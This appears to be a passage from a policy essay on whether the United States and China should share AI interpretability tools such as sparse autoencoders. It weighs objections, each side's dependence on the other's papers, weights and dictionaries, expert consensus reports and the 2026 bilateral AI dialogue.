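The United States has shared a safety tool with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A paper on SAEs similarly explains how to inspect a model without explaining how to build one. But people can also use an SAE to change what a model does, whereas a Permissive Action Link does little except prevent unauthorised detonation.

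### Objections to the argument

The exchange includes only what its owners chose to release. OpenAI published its SAEs for GPT-2 small but only a viewer for its GPT-4 SAEs. If companies held back everything that looked risky, the lack of harm from what they released is weak evidence of what would happen if they shared more.

A supporter could reply that the owners' caution evidently works, and that a government could pay for public tools while letting owners decide what to publish. This is a good reply if the government doesn't press owners to release more than they otherwise would. But companies mainly consider their own business and reputation, and a release that doesn't harm a company may still help its country's rivals. According to Stanford HAI, Meta's Llama gave many Chinese laboratories a starting point for their own models.

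Harm could also have gone unnoticed. Let p be the chance that a release leads to serious harm. If n releases have passed without visible harm, p could still be as high as about

3/n

because at that value there is a 5% chance of seeing no harm in n releases. After 30 releases, for example, the limit is about 10%. If people would notice only a fraction d of the harms, the limit becomes

3/(nd)

and with d = 1/4 it rises to about 40%. The calculation treats all releases as equally risky, which they aren't, but it shows how little reassurance a few dozen uneventful releases can provide.

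Some spillovers do become public, as when Alibaba published a paper on its language-switching work. A developer that gained a large advantage from someone else's SAE would have more reason to keep quiet. But benefits can also go unnoticed, since a company that uses a downloaded dictionary to find a dangerous fault might prefer not to announce it. The missing information therefore weakens both the second and third premises, and it is hard to say which it weakens more.

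Another objection is that the exchange concerns open models, while governments worry most about the closed ones at the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, researchers will be able to study open models as capable as today's closed ones within about a year. This makes the objection less serious for research that can wait, but it remains just as serious for checking a closed model before its release.

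Some developers already use interpretability for such checks, and to monitor models while they run. Sharing that work with a rival would reveal something about the model or the warning signs the developer looks for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* discusses secure testing facilities that hide a model's parameters from the testers and the exact tests from the developer. Interpretability work would be difficult there, because researchers need the model's activations and often want to change them. It isn't clear how much a rival could learn about a model from a large collection of its activations, and the exchange of open tools provides no evidence about this.

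Official support could even make the existing exchange harder. A joint government programme would have to check every partner for problems such as military links, while people who download public files mostly avoid such checks. The programme would also attract political attention, and legislators unfamiliar with tools such as SAELens might well ask why taxpayers were funding a project with Alibaba. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

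Governments could avoid most of these problems by funding public tools without a joint programme. In 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried out joint testing with two software platforms. Britain had built one and Singapore the other, each on its own. An American agency could pay for a new SAE suite in the same way, and researchers in Shanghai could download it without entering a partnership. Critics might still object that Chinese developers would benefit, but the agency wouldn't have to vet anyone.

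### What each country would lose without the other's work

How much a rival gains from sharing depends partly on how easily it could manage without the shared work. Suppose that from the start of 2024 American developers had withheld their new SAE suites, then also the weights of new models, and finally their papers.

Chinese projects would have lost little without the SAE suites. The Fudan group trained its own dictionaries for Llama Scope and used Gemma Scope only as a template for the release. Alibaba could have trained its own Gemma dictionaries for its language-switching experiment. Qwen-Scope would probably have looked much the same.

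Without the weights, the Fudan group would have had to choose another model for its first suite, so its suite for Qwen might have come in 2024 instead of 2026. DeepSeek would have released four small models trained on R1's output instead of six. Alibaba could still have reduced language switching in Qwen, but it could not have used recent American models to show that the method worked more generally. So the main loss would have been evidence that results apply to more than one family of models.

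American university researchers would have lost the same models. Many can't train a large model themselves, so they would probably have switched to Qwen sooner.

Withholding the papers would have hurt Chinese projects most, though they would still have had work from before 2024, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and the 2013 idea behind the Top-K rule. A Chinese group could have trained SAEs with the older sparsity penalty and might have rediscovered Top-K.

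Attribution graphs would have been harder to replace, because they combine several ideas, including transcoders, frozen attention patterns and error nodes. The Fudan group had its own way of tracing circuits by May 2024, so it would have had a starting point. But its later graphs extend Anthropic's method, and ByteDance's project improved Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder. Without Anthropic's papers, both groups would have had to invent much more themselves. Nobody can measure the delay, but it would surely have been longer than for Top-K.

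Now suppose that Chinese developers had withheld their work in the same order.

Both studies would still have been possible without Chinese dictionaries, but Shabalin and Piotrowski would have had 11 transcoders to compare instead of 13, and Karne would have had to find or train other dictionaries to repeat his measurements on Llama.

Losing Chinese weights would have been much worse. It would have ruled out the Qwen3 transcoders for circuit-tracer and Goodfire's work on R1, and left Li and colleagues with two of their six models.

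Without Chinese papers, American interpretability researchers would have lacked the Fudan group's attention graphs, ByteDance's training method, and other refinements. They would have missed only part of what the attention graphs provide, because Anthropic had already published a way to explain attention through pairs of features.

A single paper's contribution is easy to underestimate, though. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, introduced deep residual networks. The residual stream that so many of these dictionaries describe comes from that design. A person estimating in 2014 what American researchers would lose without papers from China would not have thought of residual networks.

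Chinese projects therefore depended most on American papers, while American projects depended most on Chinese weights. Trained dictionaries were the easiest resource for either side to replace, at least for groups with enough computing power. Yet they are what a government programme for interpretability would most naturally pay for. This supports the claim that such a programme would be low-risk, since it would give a rival's large developers little that they couldn't make themselves. The benefits would therefore go mostly to university groups and small companies, and a government would have to decide whether those benefits justify the cost.

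### What experts have said

Experts from both countries have agreed that rivals should share some safety research, but they haven't singled out interpretability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "areas of mutual interest", where sharing gives a competitor little advantage and benefits everyone. It draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

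The 2026 version had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Fudan. Bengio and colleagues mark several topics as areas of mutual interest:

- thresholds for unacceptable risk;
- filters that remove dangerous material from training data;
- the management of risks from open-weight models;
- hardware that can prove what a computer is running;
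- systems for reporting incidents;
- common standards for AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues don't give interpretability this label, although they say they don't mark every example. They include it among their research priorities as a possible way to find and change a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception. But they consider it unclear how much practical value it adds to simpler methods, and they make answering that question the main goal for safety research on interpretability.

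Bengio and colleagues also consider some risk evaluations suitable for cooperation, which is slightly more optimistic than Bucknall and colleagues' ratings. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest. The two works are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann contributed to both.

### What the governments have agreed

Official talks have been narrower. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics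 in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little about technical matters.

The two governments set up the dialogue at a summit in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. Both describe a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round planned for November. Neither quoted passage mentions shared research.

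Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. They thought a system for notifying each other of incidents was more likely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

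In November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, described a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet.

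After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. It is also unclear whether the officials responsible for the dialogue held a separate session that month.

Interpretability could enter the dialogue through the exchange on testing, because some developers already use it to test models before release. Officials could begin with public material by having testers in each country run the same interpretability method on one American and one Chinese open model, then compare results. The testers would learn whether they interpret the same features in the same way, without needing access to a closed model. The risks would be low by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria.

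Researchers can already make such comparisons without asking a government. In an official exercise, people on both sides would know each other and agree on a method beforehand, making it a collaboration, unlike most of the existing exchange. Triolo expects an incident channel to need technical staff too. If one country later warned the other about a dangerous behaviour in an open model, staff from both countries who had done the exercise together could examine the model and would have some experience of comparing their findings.
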